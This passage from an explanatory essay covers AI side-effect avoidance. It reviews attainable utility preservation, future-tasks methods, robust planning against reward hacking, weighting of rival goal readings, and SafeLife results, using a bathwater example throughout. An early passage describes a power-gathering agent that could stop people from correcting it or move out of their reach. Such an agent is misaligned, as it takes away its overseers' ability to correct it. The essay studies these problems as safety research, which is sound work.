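The solution to the game contains no absolute value, so if the assistant ends up with more attainable utility than the default would have given it, the bracket becomes negative and the penalty turns into a bonus. An ideal player of this game would therefore gather power. In the example where the wind is about to blow the bucket into the pool, it would save the bathwater, although AUP would penalise it for doing so. It would also collect keys, tools and money, since these might be useful for whatever the owner asks.

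Turner and colleagues warn against building such an agent. The agent may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. It may also travel too far away for people to easily reach and correct it.

The game excludes both dangers because the message always arrives at its appointed time, whatever the assistant has done, and the assistant then adopts the new goal without resistance. Under those conditions, a more powerful assistant serves its owners better. Real owners can lose the ability to send the message, so a penalty on gains in power protects a condition that always holds in the game. AUP departs from the ideal deliberately, giving up some useful help in exchange for this protection.

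There is a middle way between rewarding gains and penalising them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a forerunner of the game. The agent's current task will be followed by an unknown second task in the same environment. Every state is equally likely to be the goal of the second task, and the agent gets extra reward for being able to reach these possible goals quickly. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of their own result.

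On its own, the extra reward leads the agent to interfere, as the agent in the sushi restaurant did when it took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task set to 0, it could still get more extra reward by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to give the agent credit for a future task only as far as the default policy would also have left that task achievable. In a world without chance events, the credit for each task is the smaller of two values: its value from the agent's current state and its value from the state the default policy would have reached. The agent therefore gets no credit for gains beyond the default. They prove that, in such worlds, this removes the incentive to interfere.

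Applying the same idea to readings would change what the robot does when the owner pours away the bathwater herself. A robot that followed the game's ideal would try to stop her if it thought reading B likely enough, because in the game people never change the world and the robot learns nothing from their actions. With the limit on credit, the robot would have no reason to stop her, since the water would have gone anyway, and AUP would penalise it for trying.

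### Other ways in which AUP differs from the ideal

The game's default policy only subtracts a constant, and the proof works for any default. In AUP, the comparison with doing nothing affects behaviour, because the agent makes it afresh at every step and takes absolute values. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open its front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The planning version of AUP penalises opening the door for this reason. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no more reason to close the door than the robot had to refill the bucket it knocked over. An ideal player would close the door if the vase mattered enough to any of the possible goals.

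AUP also ignores credences. The ideal weights each reward function by its probability, while AUP gives every member of the auxiliary set equal weight when it adds up the changes. The bucket and roses examples show that this can lead to too much caution or too little.

In the bucket example, a λ of 0.67 makes the robot walk around the bucket even if its credence in reading B is only 0.001, whereas the ideal robot would kick the bucket at any credence below 0.019.

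AUP makes the robot too bold in the roses and fountain example. Suppose the primary reward is the roses reading and both readings are in the auxiliary set. Doing nothing for one step leaves each reading with a Q-value of 9. Pouring the water on the roses raises the first to 10 and lowers the second to 0, a penalty of 10 on a scale of 18. The robot loses 0.56λ once and earns rewards worth 10, so it pours unless λ is above 18. It pours even if the two readings are equally likely and the owner will answer at the next step, when the ideal robot would wait. AUP has no term for p, so the robot acts the same whether the answer is about to arrive or never will.

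The choice of primary reward explains part of this. The assistant in the game pursues the average reward, while an AUP agent usually pursues one reward function that somebody has given it. If the robot's primary reward were the average of the two readings, pouring would earn only 5, and a λ above 9 would be enough to stop it. A designer who fills the auxiliary set with readings therefore has a reason to use the average of those readings as the primary reward, at least when the agent is pursuing one of them rather than a separate errand.

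None of this proves that AUP is a bad approximation. Turner and colleagues regard existing methods for avoiding side effects as ways of doing reasonably well in the game without knowing the exact probabilities, which are hard to specify in practice. But they haven't derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game. They say that the choice of baseline, and whether to count gains, losses or both, "remains more of an art than a science", and invite others to find conditions under which AUP would be optimal. AUP agents with random auxiliary rewards scored better in the game than unpenalised agents in one of two gridworlds and about the same in the other.

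Those experiments also can't settle how to treat gains. Turner and colleagues tried a variant without the absolute value, which penalises gains and rewards losses. In both worlds it behaved the same as AUP before the message. But because it rewards losses, it would be a very bad rule for a robot standing beside a bucket of bathwater.

### Planning for the worst reading

The main alternative to preserving options is to plan cautiously over the possible rewards. The agent looks for a plan that does acceptably under all or nearly all of them and doesn't rely on anyone correcting it later. The Lavaland robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned this way.

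In the roses and fountain example, a robot that considers only the worst case never commits while there is any chance of an answer, even if its credence in the roses is 99.9%. Pouring on the roses is worth 0 if the fountain was right, while waiting at p = 0.1 is worth 4.74 under both readings. A designer can make the robot less cautious by having it judge each plan by its average value over the worst tenth of the probability. The robot then pours on the roses at p = 0.1 if its credence in them is above 0.95, about twice the credence that the ideal requires.

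*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a form of cautious planning that doesn't need a list of readings. It starts from a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants, and a reference policy, a familiar way of behaving. The true reward is assumed to have a correlation of r with the proxy over the situations that the reference policy visits. Many reward functions satisfy this, and the agent looks for the policy that does best if an adversary picks the worst of them. The method plans over this set of reward functions without assigning them probabilities.

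Liu and colleagues solve the adversary's problem exactly, which leaves the agent with one expression to maximise:

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the average proxy reward the agent earns, on a scale where the reference policy earns 0 and the proxy's variance is 1. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent's visits to different situations differ from the reference policy's. A lower r means less trust in the proxy, so the agent stays closer to familiar behaviour.

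For example, suppose the reference policy spends equal time in four rooms, and the proxy reward is 1 in the first two and −1 in the others. An agent that always stays in the first room gets a P of 1, and so does one that splits its time equally between the first two. With r = 0.9, the expression is 0.28 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second. The true reward may favour one of the two good rooms over the other. The second agent is safe either way because it uses both, even though nobody specified these two readings of the goal.

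In tests on five environments designed to tempt agents into exploiting a flawed reward, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that only penalised departures from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues also prove that the expression is a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the reference policy under the true reward. The bound holds only if the true reward is in the assumed set and the agent never does anything the reference policy never does.

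The last condition would protect the bathwater. If the reference robot has never kicked a bucket, the adversary can make kicking one arbitrarily bad, so a cautious robot won't try it, even if nobody has thought of reading B. But for the same reason, it won't try any other unfamiliar action, including adding the preservative that would keep the water from turning foul. AUP would let a robot try something new as long as the readings in its auxiliary set stayed achievable.

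Cautious planning could also help a designer choose the auxiliary rewards. In Liu and colleagues' second version, rewards are weighted sums of known features, so a person can read the adversary's worst reward as a short list of weights. That reward is the reading of the goal under which the agent's current plan does worst. A designer who finds it plausible could add it to the auxiliary set, though nobody has tested this.

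## Weighing the readings and setting the strength of the penalty

Adding a reading to the auxiliary set changes how much the others count, because AUP sums the changes in Q-value across all the readings and divides by a scale that also covers all of them. In the bucket example, with readings A (any water will do) and B (only the original water counts), the robot walked round the bucket whenever λ was above about 0.40. Suppose the designer asks more people what "keep the water" might mean and collects eight more readings, such as one that accepts any clear liquid and one that accepts a bucket slightly less than full. None of the eight depends on which water is in the bucket, so the robot has the same Q-values under each of them as under A.

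The kick still lowers the Q-value for B by 10, but the scale has grown from 20 to 100, so the kick's scaled penalty drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Each step of the walk still has a scaled penalty of 0.01. The robot now walks only if λ is above about 2.6. At λ = 1, the kick is worth 0.9 and the walk about 0.78, so the robot kicks the bucket, even though no one's view of the bathwater has changed.

The units of a single reading matter just as much. A reward of 10 for the original water expresses the same goal as a reward of 1, but the penalty protects the bathwater far more if the designer writes 10.

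| Auxiliary set | B's share of the total weight | λ above which the robot walks |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 0.40 |
| A, B and eight more readings like A | 10% | 2.6 |
| A and B, with B's rewards multiplied by ten | 91% | 0.22 |
| A and B, with A's rewards multiplied by ten | 9% | 3.0 |

In each row, the kick's scaled penalty equals B's share of the total weight. Using the plain sum therefore sets how much protection the bathwater gets, even if the designer meant only to list the readings.

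### Which rescalings change the robot's behaviour

Turner and colleagues prove in their 2019 paper which changes of units are harmless. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same positive number multiplies both the penalty and the scale by that number, so the AUP reward stays the same.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the unscaled penalty unchanged but raises the usual scale. If the designer adds 1 to every reward in the original example, each Q-value rises by 10 and the scale goes from 20 to 40. The kick's scaled penalty halves, so the robot walks only if λ is above 0.80. A designer who adds a constant to avoid dividing by zero should therefore keep it small.

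The proposition guarantees that a shift makes no difference only when the scale is itself a penalty, such as the penalty of some mild action. If the mild action is one step of the walk, with a penalty of 0.2, the kick counts as 50 walking steps however large a constant the designer adds. But this scale doesn't help with copies. Adding the eight extra readings to the set still raises the λ above which the robot walks by a factor of 6.5, from 0.004 to 0.026.

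The proposition doesn't cover a change to one reading alone, and the table shows why it couldn't. Rescaling one reading has the same effect as giving it a different weight. The designer can make the weights explicit by writing the scaled penalty as

sum over i of wᵢ × | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / sum over i of wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, ∅)

She then has to choose the weights w, which must reflect how likely each reading is and how much a loss under it matters.

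### Credences as weights

The obvious weight for a reading is the robot's credence in it, and the delayed specification game also averages over possible goals in this way. With these weights, the kick's scaled penalty in the bucket example equals the robot's credence in B. The robot walks when λ is above 0.40 if that credence is 0.5, and when λ is above 2.6 if it is 0.1. The list of ten readings above therefore had the same effect as a credence of 0.1 in B.

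Credences also solve the problem of exact copies. If reading A has a credence of 0.5 and the designer lists it nine times, she can split the 0.5 among the nine copies, and the penalty stays the same. Copies distort the penalty only when each one gets a full share of the weight by default.

It is hard to find the credence for each reading. Inverse reward design gives a probability for each one, though the probabilities depend on the prior. A list written by people gives only a count of how many people suggested each reading. If nine people out of ten say that any water will do, this shows how readily strangers think of that reading, but the owner was thinking of her husband. After an ontological crisis, she may not have decided what she meant, so the credence would have to be about a decision she hasn't made.

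A low credence can also remove the protection altogether. Footsteps disturb every reading a little, so the robot does nothing once λ is above about 30. If its credence in B is below about 0.033, no λ makes it walk. It kicks the bucket when λ is low and stands still when λ is high.

### Grouping readings that are nearly the same

A designer who has no credences in the readings can sort them into groups, give each group the same total weight and divide that weight among its members. With A and its eight relatives in one group and B in another, the robot walks again when λ is above 0.40.

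However, two readings can be near-copies for one action and rivals for another. Suppose reading C requires the water to have the right balance of salts, and restoring that balance takes the robot 30 steps. A kick lowers the attainable utility of C by about 9.6 out of 10 and that of B by 10, so C belongs with B. If the robot swaps the bathwater for an identical mixture, C loses nothing and B loses 10, so C belongs with A. The designer could compare the readings over all the actions she expects, but then the groups would depend on which actions she lists and on how similar two readings must be to share a group.

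One commenter on Armstrong's post about normalisation, discussed below, listed a property that would avoid the problem. If one divides the goals into groups, combines the goals within each group and then combines the results, the answer should not depend on the division. Credences that add up across a group have this property, but equal weights for groups don't, because splitting a group in two doubles its total weight.

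### Putting the readings on a common scale

Even with correct credences, the designer doesn't know how a loss under one reading compares with a loss under another. Philosophers have the same problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. A natural rule is to weight each theory's judgement of an option by the credence in that theory, but this requires a common unit, which the theories lack. The article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, gives an example. Average utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by average wellbeing, implies that it is wrong to halve average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism, which judges them by total wellbeing, implies that it is wrong not to, and we can't work out from either theory which wrong is greater.

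MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord start from a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They consider methods that rescale each theory's values so that some statistic is the same for every theory, and tentatively favour using the variance.

In one of their arguments, they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally, since such a theory can't affect a decision. If each option is an axis and a theory's values are coordinates, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, so theories with the same variance have the same influence. This result depends on the measure of distance. If we count only the largest difference on any axis, the same argument supports equalising the range, which is the gap between a theory's best and worst options.

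Their other argument draws on the study of voting. They ask how much a theory gains, by its own standards, when the decision-maker's credence in it rises slightly, and prove that variance normalisation is the only consistent way to make this gain the same for every theory. If they count only how often the extra credence changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, they get a different method, which equalises the average difference between two options.

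They reject the range because of cases like this one. Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories' ranges are set equal, lying is as bad under the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the second, so she should tell the murderer the truth. This holds even if her credence in the absolute theory is only 0.000001%.

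Reading B resembles the absolute theory, since the water is either the original or it isn't. Suppose the designer lists 100 equally likely plans for the robot's afternoon. The original water stays in the bucket in 90 of them, the bucket ends up with other water in 9, and it stays empty for good in 1. A plan is worth 10 under a reading that it satisfies and 0 otherwise. One plan fails to satisfy A, so A's rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. Ten plans fail to satisfy B, so B's rewards have a standard deviation of 3. Variance normalisation divides each reading's rewards by their standard deviation, which gives A three times the weight of B. B's share drops to 25%, and the robot walks only if λ is above 0.86, so at the 2019 default of 0.67 it kicks the bucket. Equalising the ranges would have kept B's share at 50%.

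So the method that treats moral theories most evenly protects the bathwater less, because B rules out more plans than A does. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that some theories may have higher stakes. The objection is stronger for an auxiliary set, because the designer wants to prevent irreparable losses, and a reading on which one careless act loses everything is a good reason for caution.

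A designer who equalises variances should only divide the rewards, without shifting their averages. In moral philosophy, shifting every theory's average to zero is convenient and changes no decision, but in AUP it would change the scale.

### What the options are, and how one counts them

The standard deviations above depend on the list of 100 plans, so a slightly different list gives different weights. Suppose the designer had listed ten ways of permanently emptying the bucket, such as tipping it to the left or to the right, instead of one. If all 109 plans are equally likely, A fails in 10 of them and B in 19. B's share of the weight rises from 25% to 43%, and the robot walks round the bucket when λ is above 0.47. At λ = 0.67, this change to the list makes the robot walk round the bucket instead of kicking it.

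Armstrong, who worked on the question with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, compares five methods in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and counts this sensitivity against every method except equalising the range. The best and worst plans remain the best and worst however many duplicates they have. He also objects that variance normalisation is sensitive to irrelevant facts. Suppose the robot will go either to the pool, where half of its plans ruin B, or to the kitchen, where half ruin A. The two readings get equal weight. Now suppose the robot notices whether the sky is cloudy when it reaches the pool. A complete plan then covers both the cloudy and the clear case, and many plans ruin B in only one. The plans therefore differ less in their expected value for B, so B's standard deviation falls and its weight rises by 41%, although clouds have nothing to do with the water.

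Both objections depend on how one counts options and situations. MacAskill and colleagues weight options by the probability the decision-maker gave them before learning anything about the world, so ten ways of emptying the bucket would together get the same weight as one. They also average the variance over the situations that might arise, and splitting a situation into two identical ones, each half as likely, doesn't change that average. They admit that this method is hard to apply, because one has to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options. Normalising within each decision separately is easier, but a robot choosing between two nearly identical steps would then treat the tiny difference between them as if as much were at stake as in the kick.

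Equalising the range is also flawed because it depends on extreme cases. If a reading rewards having as much water as possible, its best outcome is a flooded street, and on that scale losing one bucket barely changes the score. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory. But no amount of money buys back the husband's bathwater, so a dollar is worth almost nothing under B, and making it worth as much as under A would multiply B's rewards enormously. The commenter acknowledged that theories that give dollars no value could produce pathological answers.

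Armstrong's later proposal, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), scales the readings using a "random dictator", an imagined agent that picks one reading at random and pursues it. The method divides each reading's values by the gap between the highest value achievable for that reading and the value the random dictator would achieve for it. It needs no list of plans, and plans that are bad under every reading don't affect the result.

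This method can count the same credence twice, as Armstrong points out. In the roses and fountain example, suppose the robot's credence is 0.9 for the roses and 0.1 for the fountain. The water is worth 10 in the right place and nothing in the wrong one. The random dictator achieves 9 for the roses and 1 for the fountain, so the gaps are 1 and 9. After dividing by the gaps and weighting by credence, the roses count for 81 times as much as the fountain, though they are only nine times as likely. Nine equally likely readings that all favour the roses, against one for the fountain, give the same ratio. The method therefore handles near-copies worse than the plain sum, which gives a ratio of 9.

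Unlike a moral philosopher, the designer of a robot can ask one person about all the rival readings, because they all belong to the robot's owner. Even if the owner can't yet say whether she meant A or B, she may be able to say how bad it would be to have no water if she meant A, and how bad it would be to lose this water if she meant B. Another suggestion, from the comments on Armstrong's first post, is to settle as little as possible now and preserve the option of combining the goals later with a better understanding. This suits AUP well, because the weights only have to keep the readings attainable until the owner answers.

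### Choosing λ

Once the weights are fixed, λ determines how much primary reward an action must earn to offset a loss in the robot's ability to satisfy the readings. An action that makes every reading in the set unattainable has a scaled penalty of 1, so a robot with λ = 0.67 would take it for any primary reward above 0.67. The right λ therefore depends on the units of the primary reward. Turner and colleagues show that if the designer multiplies the primary reward by ten, she has to multiply λ by ten to get the same behaviour.

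In their 2019 paper, they tried a range of settings for the learning agent with random auxiliary rewards. In the world with the crate, the side effect returned at low values of λ, because the penalty was too small to outweigh the benefit of the shorter route. When λ was above 1, the agent did not reach the goal in any world, because finishing then had negative value. The limit was 1 because finishing earned a reward of 1 and made every auxiliary reward unattainable. In the bucket example, the readings remain attainable after the errand, so the limit is higher, at about 30.

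Turner and colleagues infer that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of starting with an agent that isn't cautious enough. This works in the bucket example. At λ = 100 the robot does nothing, and at about 30 it starts to walk round the bucket, so the designer can stop there. The robot would kick the bucket only if she lowered λ to 0.40, about one seventy-fourth of the value at which it first did its job.

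In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, works out when such a margin exists. The designer starts with a small impact allowance, which is roughly the inverse of λ, and raises it slowly. For example, if every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, then the allowance at which a catastrophic plan becomes the best plan is at least three times the allowance at which a reasonable plan does. The margin is only a ratio, so the starting allowance must itself be safe, and Turner again suggests the impact of making one paper clip.

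The margin also depends on the weights. With ten equally weighted readings, of which only B depends on the original water, the margin shrinks from a factor of 74 to about 11. With thirty readings it disappears, and kicking the bucket is the first action the robot takes as λ decreases. If B isn't in the set, the kick has no penalty and the robot kicks at λ = 100. A designer can't discover a missing reading by tuning λ, because the robot appears to do its job at every setting.

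She can make the choice less sensitive to the weights by trying several sets. In all four rows of the table above, and under both lists of plans, the robot walks round the bucket at any λ between 3 and 30. If the readings and the errand share a unit, she can also calculate a value for λ. Losing B is a loss of 10 such units, but the scale reduces this to B's share of the weight, so λ = 10 restores it. If we ignore the footsteps, the robot then walks round the bucket whenever its credence in B is above 0.019, as the ideal player of the delayed specification game does.

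A value of λ from one experiment means little in another. With a discount factor of 0.996 instead of 0.9, the detour barely reduces the reward of the robot beside the pool, so it walks at any λ above 0.016. Turner and his co-authors used λ = 0.67 in 2019 and λ = 0.01 in 2022, but the penalty could be much larger relative to the task reward in 2022. The 2022 agents had an unscaled penalty, which averaged the changes in Q-values over 20 random rewards. Each Q-value could be as high as 250, so the penalty for losing everything could reach 2.5. The episode also continued after the agent reached the goal, so Turner and his co-authors multiplied the reward for each step there by 0.004 to keep it from outweighing the penalty. Over 20 steps the agent could earn at most 0.08. The penalty for losing everything could therefore be about 30 times the task reward in 2022, compared with 0.67 times in 2019.

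In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ while the agent is in use, raising it after an observed violation and lowering it after safe actions. This method suits harms that people can tolerate seeing once.

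## Testing whether unseen goals stay achievable

Tuning λ can't reveal a missing reading, so a designer has to judge the robot by a goal that wasn't used in its training. She lets the robot act, then names the new goal and works out how well the robot could still pursue it from the resulting state.

Experimenters have usually run an easier test. In the five gridworlds of the 2019 comparison, they picked one harm for each world, such as a crate stuck in a corner, and checked whether the agent caused it. This test doesn't cover harms that nobody thought of in advance, such as the one to the bathwater.

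### Scoring an agent on hidden goals

In 2022 Turner and colleagues ran the harder test. They let each agent act for ten steps, revealed a hidden goal R, and gave the agent the score

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + ... + γ⁹R(s₉) + γ¹⁰V(s₁₀)

Here s₀ to s₁₀ are the states the agent passes through, and V(s₁₀) is the attainable utility of R from s₁₀. The ideal player of the delayed specification game maximises the same quantity, averaged over the possible goals and times of the answer.

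Suppose the robot beside the pool has a discount factor of 0.9, and the owner reveals reading B after ten steps. If the robot walked round the bucket, it scores 10. If it kicked the bucket at the first step, it scores 1, for the one moment when the original water was still there. If the owner had revealed reading A, the robot would score 10 either way, since the kicked bucket fills with pool water. So the test result depends on which goals the tester hides.

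Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996. If a goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step, the highest possible score is then 250. The first ten steps contribute less than 10 of that, so nearly all of the score depends on what the agent can still achieve afterward. V also assumes that the agent adopts the revealed goal at once and pursues it perfectly, so the test measures how well the goal could still be achieved from the state the agent has reached. It doesn't measure whether a real agent would accept the correction.

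### A thousand random goals

The experiment used two of the 2019 gridworlds, Options (with the crate) and Damage (with the pacing person). One agent followed the best route for its task, and the other was an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.01. Neither agent observed the hidden goals.

Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 of these goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They also tested the goal they intended, which gives a reward of 1 for standing on the goal square and subtracts 2 for the side effect, and the exact opposite of that goal. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

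| World | Random goals on which AUP scored higher | Mean gain, random goals | Median gain, random goals | Gain on the intended goal | Gain on its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 780 of 1,000 | 15.59 | 10.27 | 472 | −2 |
| Damage | 493 of 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.03 | 495 | −20 |

In Options, AUP helped on 78% of the random goals, and the mean gain was about 6% of the highest possible score. In Damage, the two agents did about equally well, though AUP's occasional gains were larger than its losses. Turner and colleagues write that they don't know why the two worlds differ.

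This may be because the person never stands still. If every state has its own random reward, an agent usually does best by going to the best state it can reach and staying there. A movable crate gives the agent more states to stay in. A pacing person changes the state at every step, so the agent can't stay in any state that includes them, and removing the person only slightly reduces the reward available under most random goals. Whatever the cause, measured by random goals, sparing the crate mattered far more than sparing the person. An owner would disagree, which is a good reason not to rely on random goals alone.

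The hidden goals also came from the same distribution as the 20 auxiliary rewards the agent had been protecting. So the test shows that protecting some random goals can help with other random goals. It is weaker evidence about the goals people have, which mostly concern a few objects and ignore everything else.

### A goal and its exact opposite

The last two columns of the table are more informative about rival readings. With a discount factor of 0.996, a deduction of 2 at every step adds up to 500, so avoiding the side effect seems to account for nearly all of the gain on the intended goal. Turner and colleagues call this result unsurprising, because they designed AUP to pass such cases.

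The opposite goal gives 2 points for the side effect and deducts 1 for standing on the goal square. AUP lost only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage, even though it had spent ten steps avoiding what this goal rewards. Turner and colleagues attribute the losses to those ten steps. An agent that has avoided the person can still bump into them after learning the opposite goal, whereas an agent that has already removed the person can't bring them back. Likewise, a robot that has walked round the bucket can still kick it if the owner turns out to want the bathwater gone.

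This pair is the closest the published experiments come to rival readings of a goal. Both goals are about the same crate or the same person but differ on what should happen to it. Neither was in the auxiliary set. If a designer considers them equally likely, the average reward is 0 in every state, so the ideal player should only preserve its options. AUP's average gain across the two goals is 235 in Options and 237.5 in Damage. It would beat the ordinary agent on average unless the designer was about 99.6% sure of the opposite goal in Options, or 96% sure in Damage.

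But real readings of a goal are rarely opposites. "Keep the water" doesn't mean "get rid of the water" to anyone who says it, and readings A and B agree about most states of the bucket. A penalty can easily protect two goals that disagree about everything an action changes, yet fail to distinguish two that nearly coincide. Both goals in the experiment also use terms that the agent's world model already contains, so the experiment can't test the case where the model represents only one kind of water.

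The tasks in these gridworlds are also easy, because the agent can reach the goal square without settling where the crate ends up. A robot told to "put the water where it belongs" can't finish without choosing between the roses and the fountain. We therefore can't infer from a high score in Options how AUP would behave when its primary reward is itself one of the readings.

### One random reward in SafeLife

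Turner and colleagues could compute the attainable utility of every hidden goal in Options and Damage because these environments have only dozens of states. SafeLife has billions, too many for this calculation, and they left hidden-goal scores there to future work. The SafeLife tests use a fixed measure of side effects instead.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced the game to grade agents on both reward and side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and earns reward for building grey patterns on blue tiles or removing red patterns. The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward.

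The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one they would have reached without the agent. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife averages the state of the world over a series of steps after the episode ends, because a small disturbance can keep growing.

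The score effectively tests one hidden goal, which is to leave the green patterns alone. However, it measures only what has happened to the patterns, so a pattern that the agent could quickly rebuild counts as much as one that is lost for good.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced the many random rewards of the gridworlds with a single one. A reward that varied arbitrarily over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn. Instead, they had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to reduce each view of the game to a single number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward without choosing what it should represent.

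The agent then learned Q-values for this reward for a million steps and its task under the AUP penalty for 3.9 million. λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during the second stage, because an agent that faces a high λ too early learns to do nothing.

The experiment compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty and used standard training methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN). A third used AUP with a cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture. The fourth, called Naive, lost reward for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. Each agent trained on sets of eight randomly generated levels and was scored on those same levels.

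| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns (append-still-easy) | 28% | Higher | Less reward |
| Build among more green patterns (append-still) | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build while new yellow cells appear at random (append-spawn) | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward |
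| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

AUP reduced side effects least in the task of removing red cells, where it caused only a quarter fewer than PPO. Its reward was worst in the level type with more green patterns, where it earned less than both agents without a penalty and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. Naive avoided side effects well in the three tasks where the world stays still unless the agent acts, because the agent causes almost every change there. When the world changed by itself, Naive wandered and achieved nothing.

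The cruder auxiliary reward did little in three of the tasks. The paper contradicts itself about the fourth, in which yellow cells appear at random. It first lists the agent using this reward among those that did extremely poorly, but later says the agent matched AUP's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO. The discussion at the end is consistent with the later statement.

Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. But AUP earned more reward than PPO in two tasks, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn. They find this intriguing because the auxiliary reward contained no information about the task.

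### What happened with more auxiliary rewards

An auxiliary set of rival readings has at least two members, so AUP's behavior in SafeLife with larger auxiliary sets is relevant. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested larger sets on the easiest building task.

| Auxiliary rewards | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
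| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

The agent did worse on both measures with four auxiliary rewards than with one, and with eight it barely did its task. This surprised the experimenters, because in the 2019 gridworlds a larger set of auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting the main task.

The number of goals probably didn't cause this result. These runs kept the autoencoder that gives one number per view, so according to the paper's description, every extra auxiliary reward was that same number or a multiple of it, with its own separately trained Q-network. Since this version of AUP averages the changes over the set, copies of one goal should have left the penalty the same or made it smaller. Errors in the learned Q-values are a more likely cause. If so, the experiment is not evidence about using a long list of different readings, but it is a warning that an agent can lose its ability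 to do anything useful when it has learned its auxiliary goals badly.

AUP had about half of PPO's side effects in this test, but 28% of them in the main comparison on the same task. The experimenters say that AUP's performance seems sensitive to which levels the generator produces.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* came closest to testing unfamiliar worlds when it gave the agent a new level in every episode. PPO had a side-effect score of 5.04 and a reward of 32.1. AUP with one number per view scored 3.93 but earned only 26.1. With 16 numbers per view, it scored 3.95 and earned 32.0, so it prevented about a fifth of the side effects with almost no loss of reward. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning* goes further by reporting scores on levels its agents had never trained on, but its method learns from SafeLife's own side-effect measurements, which AUP doesn't use.

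### Protecting possible later tasks

The future-tasks method has the same purpose as an auxiliary set: it rewards an agent for staying able to reach possible later goals. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tested it with and without a limit on the credit the agent gets for goals that would have been lost anyway.

The experiments used the sushi restaurant, a world with a vase on the shortest path, the crate world, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which boxes stand between the agent and the coins it must collect. One agent included for comparison got extra reward for being able to return to its starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in the sushi world and the average number of side effects per episode in the others.

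| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Crate | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no limit on credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with the limit, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the version with the limit got a perfect result in every world where the experimenters could run it. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the world with three boxes, so the experimenters trained a network to estimate how soon the agent can get from a given state to a given goal. The agent using these estimates caused about a third as many side effects in that world as an agent with no extra reward.

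Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reversibility agent's reward is the same as the future-tasks reward with a single possible task, returning to the start. In the crate world, the agent can't return to the start once it has moved the crate, even if it moves it the safe way. Since that goal is lost whatever the agent does, its reward no longer favors being careful, and it takes the short route. A robot whose auxiliary set contains only reading B is in the same position once the wind has knocked over the bucket.

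Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals, each consisting of one state to reach, to cover most of what people might want later. For example, if the agent breaks neither of two vases, it can still do a task that needs both. But two goals that are each achievable aren't always achievable together. A robot holding a bucket of water can water the roses or fill the fountain, but it can't do both with the same water.

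Like the AUP experiments in SafeLife, these tests count known side effects and do not score the agents on a later goal. The designer is also free to choose the probabilities of the later tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning them from human feedback. She could instead replace the full list of states with the rival readings and weight each reading by her credence in it.

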